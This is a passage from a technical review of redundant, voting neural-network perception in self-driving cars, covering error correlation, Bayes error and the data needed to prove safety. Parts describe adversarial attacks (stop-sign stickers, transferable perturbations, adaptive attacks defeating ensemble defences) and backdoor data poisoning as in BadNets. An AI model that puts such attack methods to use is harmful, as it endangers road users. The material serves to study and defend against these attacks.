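Wen and colleagues then added restarts to a three-variant system in the CARLA simulator, using the YOLOv5 detectors from their earlier test. The car drove eight routes on four maps, five times with regular restarts and five times without. Each run lasted about 30 seconds, so they shortened the average time before a detector was compromised to 8 seconds, and the time before it stopped working to 16 seconds. In the runs with regular restarts, the system restarted one detector every 3 seconds.

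The car had no collisions in 40 runs with regular restarts and collided in 33 of 40 without them. On one route, the researchers also varied the interval:

| Time between regular restarts | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 0 of 5 |
| 5 seconds | 1 of 5 |
| 7 seconds | 2 of 5 |
| 9 seconds | 3 of 5 |

The trend is clear, although there were only five runs per interval. The researchers did not test one detector on its own with the same restarts, so the comparison shows the value of restarts more than the value of having three variants. The restarts also favoured compromised detectors with a probability of two thirds, which a real system could do only if it could identify them. Every restart made the detector healthy again, but an attacker who knows a weakness in the software may be able to exploit it again immediately.

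#### Protecting the voter

Wen and colleagues assume that attackers cannot reach the voter. deVadoss and Artzt consider designs in which the modules exchange votes among themselves, so that a compromised module can send different answers to different modules. Computer scientists call this a Byzantine fault. To tolerate f such modules, a system needs at least

N = 3f + 1

modules, of which 2f + 1 must agree. Tolerating one therefore takes four modules, three of which have to agree. With a trusted voter that receives every output directly, three modules are enough.

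deVadoss and Artzt give the example of a car in which four modules identify an object as a plastic bag and one identifies it as a person. The car drives on because the majority outvotes the supposedly faulty module. But if the object is a person, the same vote has suppressed the only correct warning. The formula assumes that no more than f modules are wrong, and one misleading image can make most of them wrong without damaging any.

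### Why one altered image can fool several networks

Researchers call altered images like those in the traffic-sign tests adversarial examples. For an image x, the attacker looks for an image x′ that the network misreads, with no pixel changed by more than a limit ε:

max |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε.

An attacker can also alter the object itself. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) put black and white stickers on a stop sign. The classifier they targeted classified it as a speed limit sign in 84.8% of the video frames recorded from a moving car.

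Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found in *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (2013) that images altered to fool one network often fooled others, including networks trained on different data. Because of this effect, called transfer, an attacker can prepare an image on their own network without access to the one in the car.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) offer an explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. Images contain faint patterns that people do not notice but that help to predict the class. Networks trained for the same task tend to learn many of the same patterns, so altering those patterns affects them all. To test this, the researchers altered photographs until a network assigned them to a different class, then labelled them with that class. A photograph that still looked like a dog might be labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these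 photographs recognised ordinary, correctly labelled images far more often than chance would allow, so the faint patterns must have contained information about the classes.

An attack that transfers from one network to others does not always defeat a comparer, because the networks must also give the same wrong answer. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2017), Liu, Chen and colleagues found that an image altered to fool one network often made others wrong, but seldom made them choose the wrong class the attacker wanted. When they altered images to fool several networks at once, other networks chose the intended class much more often. An attacker who targets several networks at once therefore has a better chance of defeating a comparer than one who targets a single network.

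#### Why different weaknesses are not enough

A simplified calculation shows how diversity can limit the transfer of an attack from one network to another. For each network, some direction of change in the image lowers the score of the correct class fastest. If two networks are equally sensitive and the angle between their directions is φ, an attack along the first network's direction lowers the second network's score by cos φ times as much as the first's. The attack transfers fully when φ is 0 degrees and not at all when φ is 90 degrees.

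But the attacker can also choose a direction between the two. If they are at 90 degrees, a change along the middle direction lowers each network's score 71% (1/√2) as much as a change of the same size aimed at that network alone. The attacker can therefore fool both networks with a change only about 1.4 times as large as the one needed to fool a single network. The same change defeats a majority vote among three, since the attacker needs to fool only two of them. Real networks do not respond this simply, but the calculation shows why preventing transfer is easier than preventing an attack on the whole system.

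### Networks trained to resist the same attack

Several groups have trained networks together to reduce transfer. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) introduced a method called ADP in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*. It leaves the networks free to agree on the correct class but rewards them for distributing the remaining probability differently. For a 50 sign, one network might have 80 as its second choice and another 30. For two networks, the measure of diversity is

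1 − cos² θ,

where θ is the angle between their lists of probabilities for the wrong classes. It is 0 if the lists have the same proportions and 1 if the networks put their remaining probability on entirely different classes.

*DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) targets the faint patterns more directly. Training slightly alters an image of one class, such as a 50 sign, until one network's internal response resembles its response to another class, such as an 80 sign. The other networks then learn to classify the altered image as a 50 sign. Repeating this for every network makes the networks less likely to rely on the same patterns.

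*TRS* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives a mathematical reason why different directions alone are not enough. If a network's response changes abruptly around an image, a direction that is harmless at the original image may be harmful a short distance away. TRS therefore trains the networks both to have different directions and to respond smoothly to small changes.

All three methods reduced transfer in their developers' tests, but stronger attacks removed much of the apparent protection against an attacker who knows the whole system. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated 13 published defences, including ADP, by adapting the attack to each.

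*MORA* (Yu, Gao and Xu, 2022) describes a more general problem with the tests. Standard attacks add up the directions that would fool the individual networks. When a defence has pushed these directions apart, they can partly cancel out, and the attack fails even though an image that would fool the group exists. The paper's attack avoids this by adjusting the weight of each network as it runs. With pixel changes of at most 0.02, about five of the 255 brightness steps, it reduced the accuracy of most of the defended groups tested on CIFAR-10 to zero or near zero. It worked whether the system counted votes, averaged probabilities or added raw scores.

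The same thing happened with a newer defence that combines predictions from several layers of one network and several resolutions of the image. Its developers reported strong results, but Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024) lowered its accuracy under attack from 62% to 4% on CIFAR-10 in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*. The defence had mainly made harmful images harder for the earlier attacks to find.

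A more dependable defence is adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered to fool it. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports about 74% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a single large network under attacks that could change each pixel by at most eight brightness steps. This result supports putting the computing power into one better network, at least against this threat. The network still misread about a quarter of the images, however. Engineers can also combine several networks trained this way.

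Vehicle research from 2025 has not shown that redundancy solves the problem. In the traffic-sign voting tests, the combined system made fewer severe errors under attack than the single networks, but the two probably faced different altered images. Wen and colleagues imitated attacks by corrupting weights, which does not test resistance to altered images. deVadoss and Artzt proposed a design but did not test it. A convincing test would attack the complete system, including its voter, with a method chosen to defeat it. If the system uses a comparer, the test would also have to count withheld decisions, because an attacker who cannot make the variants agree on a wrong sign may still be able to make the car stop.

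### Tampered training data

An attacker can also add, remove or change training images before the networks are trained, which is called data poisoning. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, trained a network that read ordinary traffic signs normally but mistook a stop sign with a small sticker on it for a speed limit sign. If three variants learn from the same poisoned images, all three may learn this response and agree on the wrong answer whenever the sticker appears.

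Training each network on separate data can limit the damage from tampered training images. Levine and Feizi (2021) turned this into a mathematical guarantee in *Deep Partition Aggregation*. Their method divides the training images into k partitions, trains one network on each, and outputs the class with the most votes. A fixed rule assigns each image to a partition based only on its content, so adding or removing one image does not move any others. Training must also be exactly repeatable, so that an unaffected partition always produces the same network.

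Each image that the attacker adds or removes therefore affects one partition, one network and at most one vote. Suppose the winning class has n₁ votes and the runner-up has n₂. In the worst case, each affected network switches from the winner to the runner-up. After r such changes, the winner has n₁ − r votes and the runner-up n₂ + r. The winner stays ahead if

n₁ − n₂ > 2r.

Suppose 31 of 50 networks read a sign as 50, 12 read it as 80 and the other seven choose other signs. The margin is 19 votes, so an attacker who adds or removes up to nine images cannot change the output. In the worst case, nine networks switch from 50 to 80, and 50 still wins by 22 votes to 21. If the margin is exactly twice the number of images added or removed, the worst case is a tie, and the system's tie-breaking rule decides the result.

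Changing an existing image can count as two changes, because the altered version may fall in a different partition from the original. Changing only a label counts as one if the partition depends on the image alone. The guarantee also requires the networks to be separate in every other respect. If they all start from the same pretrained weights, poisoned images in the pretraining data can affect every vote.

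The protection lowers accuracy because each network trains on only a fraction of the data. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so 50 partitions leave each network with about 1,000. Levine and Feizi's system correctly classified about 70% of unaltered test images, far fewer than one network trained on the full set. For at least half of the test images, its answer was correct and would have stayed correct after nine insertions into the training set, about one for every 5,500 original images. On MNIST, a much easier collection of handwritten digits, the number of insertions was over 500. With only three variants, even a unanimous vote tolerates just one added or removed image.

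The guarantee concerns changes to the training data, so it does not protect against an altered sign on the road. It also guarantees only that the output will stay the same. Levine and Feizi could check whether that output was correct because their test images were labelled, but a car on the road has no labels to check against. If none of the 50 partitions contains an overturned lorry, all 50 networks may classify one as open road. The method would then guarantee that adding or removing up to 24 training images could not change this wrong answer.

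## Why no number of networks guarantees a correct decision

Training many networks on separate data can protect a vote against tampering, but it cannot guarantee that the vote is correct. All the networks can be wrong together even when nobody attacks the system, every chip works and each network is as good as it can be. The image may fit more than one answer, or the same input may be hard for most of the networks. An object may be missing from all the training data. People may also disagree about the right answer.

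### Images that fit more than one answer

A parked van produces the same camera image whether or not a child is standing behind it. Distance and fog similarly reduce different objects to the same few grey pixels. Suppose a certain patch of pixels shows a pedestrian 70% of the time and a post 30% of the time. The most accurate rule is to answer "pedestrian" every time, which is wrong in 30% of cases. A hundred networks, each as accurate as possible, would all follow this rule and mistake the same posts for pedestrians, so comparing their answers would not reveal the errors.

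Statisticians call the rule that always gives the most likely answer the Bayes classifier. Theisen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating State-of-the-Art Classification Models Against Bayes Optimality*, define the Bayes error as the probability that this classifier is wrong. It is also known as the irreducible error. If P(y|x) is the probability of answer y given input x, the irreducible error is

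1 − E[max P(y|x)],

where max selects the most likely answer for each input and E averages over all inputs. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) uses the same formula for the opposite purpose. It raises the irreducible error of a data set on purpose, so that nobody can train a good network on it.

If the ambiguous pixels make up 2% of a car's inputs and all other inputs determine the answer, the irreducible error is 0.02 × 0.3, or 0.6%. Two perfect variants would both be wrong on the same 0.6% of inputs. Multiplying their error rates would give 0.0036%, which is far too low because their errors have a correlation of 1.

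Processing the image differently for each variant does not remove this limit, because the variants and the voter together still amount to one rule applied to one image, however many variants there are. Theisen and colleagues prove that the irreducible error stays the same under any reversible transformation, such as inverting the colours. An irreversible step, such as blurring, can only discard information, so it cannot lower the error.

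Some photographs in standard test sets seem to be of this kind. *ImageNet-Hard* (2023) gave image classifiers the best possible zoom for each ImageNet photograph. With this zoom, even the 11-year-old AlexNet could label over 90% of the photographs correctly, but no model reached 100%. Some of the remaining photographs were too dark, blurred, noisy or obstructed. Others showed several objects, but the answer key didn't include all of them.

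### What a growing vote settles on

Even when an image does determine the answer, more votes may not help. In the earlier example of easy and hard inputs, each network has a 1% chance of being wrong on the easy 95% of inputs and an 80% chance on the hard 5%. The table shows what happens as more of these networks vote.

| Networks | Vote wrong, easy inputs | Vote wrong, hard inputs | Vote wrong, all inputs |
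|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 80% | 4.95% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 89.6% | 4.51% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 94.2% | 4.71% |
| 7 | Almost 0% | 96.7% | 4.83% |
| Very many | 0% | 100% | 5% |

Three networks give the best result. Voting among three already removes nearly all the errors on easy inputs, so adding more networks mainly makes the vote more likely to be wrong on hard ones. A very large number of networks performs slightly worse than a single network.

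Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) state the general rule in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*. If the variants err independently on any given input, a plurality vote converges, as more variants are added, on the answer that a single variant is most likely to give. With an unlimited number of variants, the vote's accuracy is therefore the share of inputs for which that answer is right. As in Partridge and Yates's letter test, the winning answer does not need a majority.

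They also derive a limit on how much voting can change the accuracy when there are only two possible answers:

|π − a| ≤ 2a(1 − a)(1 − ρ),

where a is the average accuracy of one variant, π the accuracy of an endless vote and ρ the error correlation. The same limit holds for a strict majority among more answers, since that depends only on whether over half the variants are right. For the five letter networks described earlier, with an accuracy of 91% and a correlation of 0.67, it comes to 5.4 percentage points. Their actual majority vote gained about one.

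Fortuna and Bertalanič tested the rule with 13 language models, drawing up to 30 answers from each. On a set of school mathematics problems, a single answer was right 34.3% of the time on average, and at least one of 30 was right on 54.4% of problems. A vote among five answers was right 34.1% of the time. Across the tasks, the rule predicted the voting results to within 0.5 points on average. The models mostly had to answer before explaining their reasoning, which probably lowered all the scores. Repeated answers from one model are also more like networks retrained from new starting weights than like networks with different sensors. Groups of different models did much better than their average member on these tasks, but no better than their best one.

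Averaging numbers has a similar limit. Suppose that, in a certain scene, networks overestimate the distance to a lorry by b = 3 metres on average, and their individual estimates scatter around that value with a standard deviation of σ = 2 metres. The mean squared error of N averaged estimates is

b² + σ²/N.

The root-mean-square error is 3.6 metres for one network and 3.2 metres for three, and the bias the networks share keeps it from falling below 3 metres however many are averaged. When the language models estimated unfamiliar quantities, shared bias made up about 87% of the squared error, measured on a logarithmic scale. Averaging reduced the error by only about 6%.

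### The error floor for correlated models

Difficulty usually varies gradually instead of falling into two groups. Turkmen and colleagues allow for this by giving each yes-or-no question the hidden difficulty mentioned earlier. The hidden score of model j is

Zⱼ = √r × U + √(1 − r) × ξⱼ.

U is the part of the score that all models share on a question, and ξⱼ is the part specific to model j. Both follow a standard normal distribution. The correlation between two models' hidden scores is r, which differs from the error correlation ρ. A model is wrong when its score falls below Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so each model has error rate p.

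With endlessly many models, the individual parts no longer affect the result. More than half of the models are wrong whenever √r × U is below Φ⁻¹(p), which happens with probability

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p)/√r).

Turkmen and colleagues prove that this limit holds even for the best possible way of combining the answers. The table gives the limit for models with a 5% error rate and the error correlation that each value of r implies.

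| Hidden correlation r | Error correlation ρ | Error rate with endlessly many models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.05% |
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 1.0% |
| 0.75 | 0.41 | 2.9% |

The 1% floor from the earlier comparison with a single better model therefore requires an error correlation of only 0.20.

This floor applies to a system that has to answer every time. Wrong majorities are often narrow, so the system can avoid many errors by withholding close decisions. For r = 0.50, answering only when at least 80% of the models agree reduces wrong answers from 1% to about 0.08%, with about 7% of decisions withheld. Many variants can be more useful for recognising hard inputs than for deciding them correctly.

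The theorem assumes equally accurate models, equal correlations and a smooth spread of difficulty. Turkmen and colleagues found that a version with unequal correlations closely matched the errors of 12 language models on medical questions, where the average hidden correlation was 0.55. The best five-model group they selected was wrong on 16.3% of questions, compared with about 17% for the best single model. Whether perception networks follow the same pattern is unknown.

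### Objects missing from every training set

All the variants may miss a sofa lying in the road if none of them has learned from a similar picture, even when the sofa is clearly visible and a person would recognise it at once. This error is reducible, because the image contains the information needed to recognise the sofa. Theisen and colleagues likewise distinguish difficulty caused by too few examples from difficulty in the data themselves.

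Collecting a separate training set for each variant reduces the problem less than it might seem. If a kind of object appears in a share f of all images, a training set of n images contains none with probability

(1 − f)ⁿ.

If an object appears in one image in a million, a set of 100,000 images has a 90% chance of not containing it. With three such sets, there is still a 74% chance that none of them contains it.

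Each such object is rare, but there are many kinds. Suppose there are 1,000, which together appear in about 0.1% of images. About 740 of them would be missing from all three training sets. If variants always failed on objects they had never seen, all three would fail together on about 0.074% of images. Three variants that each failed independently on 1% of images would all fail together on only 0.0001%. The estimate is rough. It may be too high because a network may handle an unseen sofa correctly if it resembles other obstacles, or too low because one training example is often too few to learn from.

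The networks can also share a gap in their specification. If engineers give every network only the classes "car", "cyclist" and "pedestrian", none of them can classify a sofa correctly, however much data they were trained on.

Khokhar and colleagues point out that the features that make an unfamiliar input hard to classify can also make it easier to detect as unfamiliar, if engineers can describe the familiar inputs precisely. Engineers can test this kind of detection by removing a class from the training data and showing it to the system later, but this simulates only the gaps that someone has thought of.

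### When people disagree about the label

Every measured error rate depends on labels assigned by people. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimates that an average of at least 3.3% of the labels across ten widely used test sets are wrong.

A larger problem with labels for detectors is that many objects have none. For *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026), Penquitt, Klees and colleagues had four datasets relabelled, including two of street scenes, KITTI and Cityscapes. Annotators marked every possible object in three rounds, others drew the boxes, and at least 11 people judged the class of each object. Experts then checked 500 or 600 images from each dataset for visible objects missing from the old and new labels.

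| Collection | Objects missing from the original labels | Objects missing from the new labels |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 41.5% | 11.6% |
| Pascal VOC | 18.6% | 9.3% |
| COCO | 13.1% | 6.1% |
| Cityscapes | 11.1% | 3.8% |

The KITTI figure is so high partly because it includes areas that the original annotators had marked as "don't care". Many of the missing objects are also small or doubtful. Penquitt and colleagues found 22,710 missing boxes in KITTI when they counted every object whose class had a probability of at least 50%. When they counted only objects at least 40 pixels tall with a probability of at least 80%, they found 961. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) estimates that KITTI's original labels miss between 42 and 683 pedestrians, depending on the minimum size and probability. The number of mistakes in the labels therefore depends on what people agree to count as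 a pedestrian.

Missing labels also affect training. If distant pedestrians are unlabeled and so count as background, every variant trained on those labels may learn to ignore them. *Label Convergence* (Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst, 2024) cites an experiment by Xu and colleagues in which removing a fifth of the training labels lowered a detector's mAP from about 0.70 to 0.65.

Wrong labels in the test data can make independent errors look like shared ones, as may have happened in the tests on letters and photographs. If two variants are each wrong on 1% of images, independently, and 3.3% of the labels are wrong, each variant's measured error rate is about 4.3%, and their measured error correlation is about 0.77 instead of 0. Engineers should therefore check the labels of images on which all their variants fail before attributing the failures to the variants.

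Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst measured disagreement between annotators directly. They used 5,000 images that two people had labelled separately, taken from LVIS, a dataset with 1,203 classes. They estimated from the contradictions between the two sets of labels that no detector could score more than about 0.63 to 0.68 mAP. The best detectors were already at the upper end of this range, so they concluded that current models are powerful enough for the task and that the labels now limit the scores.

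That conclusion goes too far for a vehicle. Their version of mAP uses overlap thresholds as strict as 0.95, so two people who both found the pedestrian can still count as disagreeing about the box. Agreement between two people is also not always the highest score a detector can reach. If two people are each right 90% of the time, independently, both are right in 81% of cases, but a perfect detector would match each of them in 90%.

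Some disagreements about labels have no right answer to discover. People can clearly see a life-size photograph of a person on the side of a bus and still disagree on whether to label it "person". A clearer labelling rule could settle this, but a better camera would not. In a car's perception system, the rule should probably depend on whether the object could step into the road.

### Attempts to measure the irreducible error

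Engineers would like to know how close their networks are to the irreducible error, because adding more variants is pointless once the networks reach it. *Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations* (2025) notes that the Bayes classifier requires the true probabilities, which are rarely known outside artificial problems. Researchers therefore have to estimate the irreducible error indirectly.

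Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, use disagreement between people. If a share cᵢ of the annotators assign image i to one of two classes, the estimate is the average of

min(cᵢ, 1 − cᵢ).

Three images with shares of 100%, 90% and 60% contribute 0, 0.1 and 0.4, which average to an estimate of 16.7%. For Fashion-MNIST, small pictures of clothing that the researchers divided into two classes, the estimate was 3.48%. An ordinary network, ResNet-18, was wrong on 3.85% of the images. If the estimate is right, even the best possible network would eliminate less than a tenth of ResNet-18's errors.

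On CIFAR-10, however, a newer network, the Vision Transformer, had a lower error rate than the estimated minimum. Ishida and colleagues traced the contradiction to the labels. The collection's creators had found the photographs by searching for a class name and shrunk them to 32 by 32 pixels, whereas the later annotators saw only the shrunken versions and were less certain. When the researchers scored the network against answers drawn from these annotators, its error rate was at or slightly above the estimate.

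*Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that such estimates can be too low or too high. Too few annotators make the estimate too low. With only one per image, there is no disagreement, so the estimate is zero. With about 50 per image, as on CIFAR-10, the shortfall is at most 0.28 percentage points. The estimate is too high when annotators are less certain than they should be. The paper corrects for this by adjusting the shares to fit the original labels while keeping the images in the same order, from least to most likely to belong to the class.

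This correction works if the annotators ranked the images correctly, but matching the overall frequencies is not enough. If half the images show animals, giving every image a 50% probability of showing one matches the frequencies. The estimated irreducible error would then be 50%, even if anyone could tell which images show animals. Since nobody knows the true irreducible error for real photographs, Ushio and colleagues tested the methods by replacing some labels with random ones and checking whether the estimate rose by the right amount.

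Another approach uses a simple classifier that copies the label of the most similar training example. *Deterministic Bounds on Accuracy and Stability of Metric-Space Regression and Classification* (2026) cites Cover and Hart's 1967 result that, with unlimited training examples, this classifier is wrong at most twice as often as the Bayes classifier. Half its error rate is therefore a lower limit on the irreducible error. On the ambiguous pixels above, it would answer "pedestrian" 70% of the time and "post" 30%, and be wrong in 42% of cases. The lower limit would then be 21%, compared with the true value of 30%. Real training sets are finite, so the limit is only approximate.

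Theisen and colleagues instead trained a model to generate images like those in a collection and calculated the exact irreducible error for the generated images. Networks came very close to this minimum error in some tests but not all. The result applies to the real collection only to the extent that the generated images resemble it, and the calculation needed too much memory for images much larger than 32 by 32 pixels. A car's camera produces far larger images containing many objects, so none of these figures can serve as the irreducible error of a driving system.

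### Missed pedestrians and false alarms

When an image is too ambiguous to tell a pedestrian from a post, someone has to choose which mistake the system should make. Suppose that 70 of 100 ambiguous patches show pedestrians and the other 30 show posts. A car that brakes for all of them brakes unnecessarily for 30 posts, while a car that brakes for none fails to brake for 70 pedestrians.

The same choice arises with a whole set of images. Suppose the best possible reading of 10,000 images gives a 99% probability of a pedestrian for 800 of them, 70% for 100, 20% for another 100 and 0.1% for the remaining 9,000.

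| The car brakes when the probability is at least | Missed pedestrians | False alarms | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99 | 8 | 107 |
| 70% | 29 | 38 | 67 |
| 20% | 9 | 118 | 127 |
| 0.1% (always) | 0 | 9,109 | 9,109 |

No voting rule can reduce the errors in one column without increasing those in the other, because the rule in each row already brakes for the images most likely to show a pedestrian. A vote among real variants will usually do worse than these figures, and in that case better variants can reduce both kinds of error. But for any fixed set of variants, requiring more votes before braking never reduces the misses, and requiring fewer never reduces the false alarms. No setting can recover an object that all the variants missed, and in the test with five detectors, all five missed some objects.

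The rule with the fewest errors is not necessarily the safest. If a missed pedestrian is M times as harmful as a false alarm, braking causes less harm on average when the probability of a pedestrian is above

1/(M + 1).

For M = 10, the threshold is about 9%, so the car should also brake for the images with a 20% probability. This nearly doubles the total errors, from 67 to 127, but reduces the harm from the equivalent of 328 false alarms to 208. A majority vote does not depend on M. Perfect variants that output only the most likely class would all output "no pedestrian" at 20%, and the car would drive on. The voter needs their probabilities to make the safer choice, which is to brake.

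### More frames, better sensors and more data

Engineers can reply that a car seldom has to decide from one image. The irreducible error depends on the input, so it can change with each new image. An object that could be a pedestrian or a post at 80 metres covers four times as many pixels at 40 metres.

A formula that Theisen and colleagues give for a simple case shows how much this can help. Suppose that pedestrians and posts are equally common and that some measurement, such as apparent width, follows a normal distribution with the same spread for both. If the two averages are d standard deviations apart, the irreducible error is

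1 − Φ(d/2).

For d = 2, the error is 15.9%. Averaging four frames with independent noise halves the spread, which raises d to 4 and lowers the error to 2.3%. A sensor with half the noise achieves the same with a single frame.

But successive frames are rarely independent, because the same fog or lens dirt affects them all. If the noise in any two frames has a correlation of 0.5, four frames lower the error only to 10.3%, and no number of frames lowers it below 7.9%. A different sensor may remove part of this shared noise. Higher resolution may also help, since Ishida and colleagues describe the 28-by-28-pixel images of clothing as ambiguous and the larger originals as much clearer.

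With more training data, the variants can learn about sofas in the road and bring their errors closer to the minimum, but the added data cannot lower the minimum for an image already taken. Correcting the labels also helps, because variants trained on the corrected labels no longer reproduce the old mistakes.

These improvements could make wrong decisions much rarer, and the argument doesn't imply a permanent limit on perception. But at any moment the car has only the frames and sensor readings it has collected so far, and it may have to brake before more arrive. If a child is behind a parked van, another hundred frames may show only the van. The car can still slow down because of the van, without any network having to decide whether a child is behind it.

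## Whether the remaining error rate can be shown to be low enough

Since some wrong decisions will always remain, engineers have to show that they are rare enough. The most direct way is to test the system on many inputs and count its errors. Showing that the error rate is low enough for a vehicle this way takes more data than anyone could realistically label.

### What a test without errors proves

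Suppose a system is wrong on each test input with probability p, independently of the other inputs. The probability that it makes no errors in N tests is

(1 − p)ᴺ ≈ e^(−pN).

If the error rate p is 3/N, the probability of passing N tests without an error is about e⁻³, or 5%. A system with a higher error rate would pass even less often. After N tests without an error, the engineer can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 3/N. Ten thousand images without an error support only the claim that the rate is below 0.03%, even if the true rate is far lower.

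For a confidence of 1 − α, the number of error-free tests needed to support a rate below p is

N = −ln(α)/p.

Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below p takes about 3/p test inputs without an error. The number rises to 4.6/p for 99% confidence and 9.2/p for 99.99%. If the system makes one error during the test, 95% confidence takes 4.7/p inputs. The inputs also have to be typical of those on the road and largely independent of one another, which successive frames are not.

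### 1.5 trillion labelled frames

Gottschalk and colleagues applied this rule to German roads. In 2019, about four people died there for every billion kilometres driven, or one per 250 million kilometres. The researchers assumed that a test needs only one frame every 10 metres, since frames closer together show much the same scene. They also assumed that people would expect an automated car to be at least ten times as safe as a human driver, and that perception errors may account for at most half of the remaining deaths.

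| Step | Frames |
|---|---|
| One frame every 10 metres for 250 million km | 25 billion |
| Three times as many, for 95% confidence | 75 billion |
| Ten times as many, for a car ten times as safe | 750 billion |
| Twice as many, because perception gets half of the permitted risk | 1.5 trillion |

These are the most favourable values they considered. The least favourable ones give 23,000 trillion frames.

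Someone also has to label the frames so that the engineer knows when the system is wrong. At five minutes per frame and the German minimum wage, labelling 1.5 trillion frames would cost €1.16 trillion, about a third of Germany's economic output in 2019. The labels would have to be almost perfect, because at the error rates in today's public test sets, labelling mistakes would far outnumber the system errors the test is meant to detect.

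The researchers call several of the assumptions ad hoc. Without the demand for a tenfold improvement, 150 billion frames would be enough, and counting injuries instead of deaths would lower the number needed about a hundredfold, but neither change would make the direct test practical. A labelled frame can show that the system missed a pedestrian but not that the pedestrian would have died, so the test would also need a rule for deciding which errors count as fatal.

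*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) reached a similar conclusion for the United States, where human drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that automated cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. The required distance is far shorter than in the German calculation, mainly because the cars do not have to be shown to be safer than human drivers.

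A real fleet will probably have some fatal crashes, and the company will then have to estimate the fatality rate. Kalra and Paddock calculate that an estimate to within 20% would take data on about 96 deaths. If the cars had the same fatality rate as human drivers, they would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to produce that data, which would take the same 100 cars 400 years.

### What two independent channels would save

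Redundancy seems to make it easier to show that the error rate is low enough. If a car has two independent perception channels and fails only when both miss the same danger, each channel's error rate only has to be as low as the square root of the rate tolerable for the car, as in Mobileye's calculation.

In the German example, perception is allowed at most one fatal failure in 5 billion kilometres. If two channels fail independently, each can fail once in about 71,000 kilometres. For 95% confidence in the whole system, the engineer needs 97.5% confidence in each channel, which takes about 3.7 times the 71,000 kilometres, or 261,000 kilometres, without a failure. Testing both channels on separate data takes 522,000 kilometres, or 52 million frames. Labelling them at the same price per frame would cost about €40 million, which a large company could afford.

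The result depends on what counts as failing together. Gottschalk and colleagues calculated failures per kilometre. The same calculation per frame gives only 5.2 million frames, because it assumes the channels are independent from frame to frame and that only failures in the same frame matter. A channel that misses a cyclist often does so for many frames in a row, so the calculation per kilometre is safer.

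### How a small correlation removes the saving

If each channel fails with probability p and the failures have a correlation of ρ, both fail with probability p² + ρp(1 − p), as with the pairs of letter networks. A safe channel has a very small p, so 1 − p is almost 1 and

P(both fail) ≈ ρp + p².

In the example, p is about 0.000014 per kilometre. Even with ρ = 0.01, the first term is about 700 times as large as the second. To bring the joint failure rate back to one in 5 billion kilometres, each channel would have to fail no more than once in 50 million kilometres. That reduces the data requirement only about a hundredfold from the original target, to 15 billion frames. The requirement rises to 37 billion frames with separate data for each channel and the stricter confidence level.

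The next table extends the calculation to other correlations, with separate test data for each channel.

| Error correlation | Frames needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 52 million |
| 0.00001 | 74 million |
| 0.0001 | 380 million |
| 0.01 | 37 billion |
| 0.24 (digits from different angles) | 890 billion |
| 0.71 (letters, same training images) | 2.6 trillion |

The saving in test data is close to that of independent channels only if the correlation ρ is no larger than the failure rate of a single channel. Above a correlation of about 0.4, testing the two channels separately takes more data than testing the whole system directly. The correlations for digits and letters come from much simpler tasks than driving. Gottschalk and colleagues consider even a correlation as low as 0.01 rare in nature.

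### Why a low correlation is so hard to prove

An engineer might still hope to measure the correlation and show that it is low enough. If the true correlation is zero, an estimate from N observations has a standard error of about 1/√N. To show with 95% confidence that ρ is below p, the engineer needs

1.645/√N ≤ p, so N ≥ 2.7/p².

But p² is the tolerable failure rate of the whole system. The number of frames needed is 3 divided by this rate for the direct test and 2.7 divided by it for the correlation test. In the German example, the correlation test would need about 1.35 trillion frames, compared with 1.5 trillion for the direct test.

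The standard error is only a rough approximation for such rare failures, but counting them directly leads to the same difficulty. The relevant failures are those in which both channels fail together, and showing that these happen less than once in 5 billion kilometres requires observing about 15 billion kilometres of driving.

The 52-million-frame test gives almost no information about whether the channels' failures are dependent. To pass, each channel must drive its 261,000 kilometres without a failure, so there are no failures to compare. Even if both channels drove the same 261,000 kilometres, the 3/N rule would show only that they fail together less than once in 87,000 kilometres, a limit more than 50,000 times the tolerable rate.

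### Earlier results from aircraft software

Engineers had encountered the same problem in aircraft. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a flight-control system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must not exceed one in a billion. At that limit, the system would run for an average of 10 billion hours before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years.

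Butler and Finelli also calculated how independence affects the probability that the whole system fails. In their example, three programs run once a second, each has a one-in-a-million chance of failing per run, and the system takes a majority vote. If the failures are independent, the system's probability of failure is about one in 100 million per hour. Without independence, they put it anywhere between zero and about 1% per hour.

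A long test can make the assumption of independent failures look better than it is. In one example, each program fails once in 100,000 hours, so two would fail together about once in 10 billion hours if their failures were independent. If they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would still probably show no joint failure. An engineer who took this as proof of independence would overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of several hundred.

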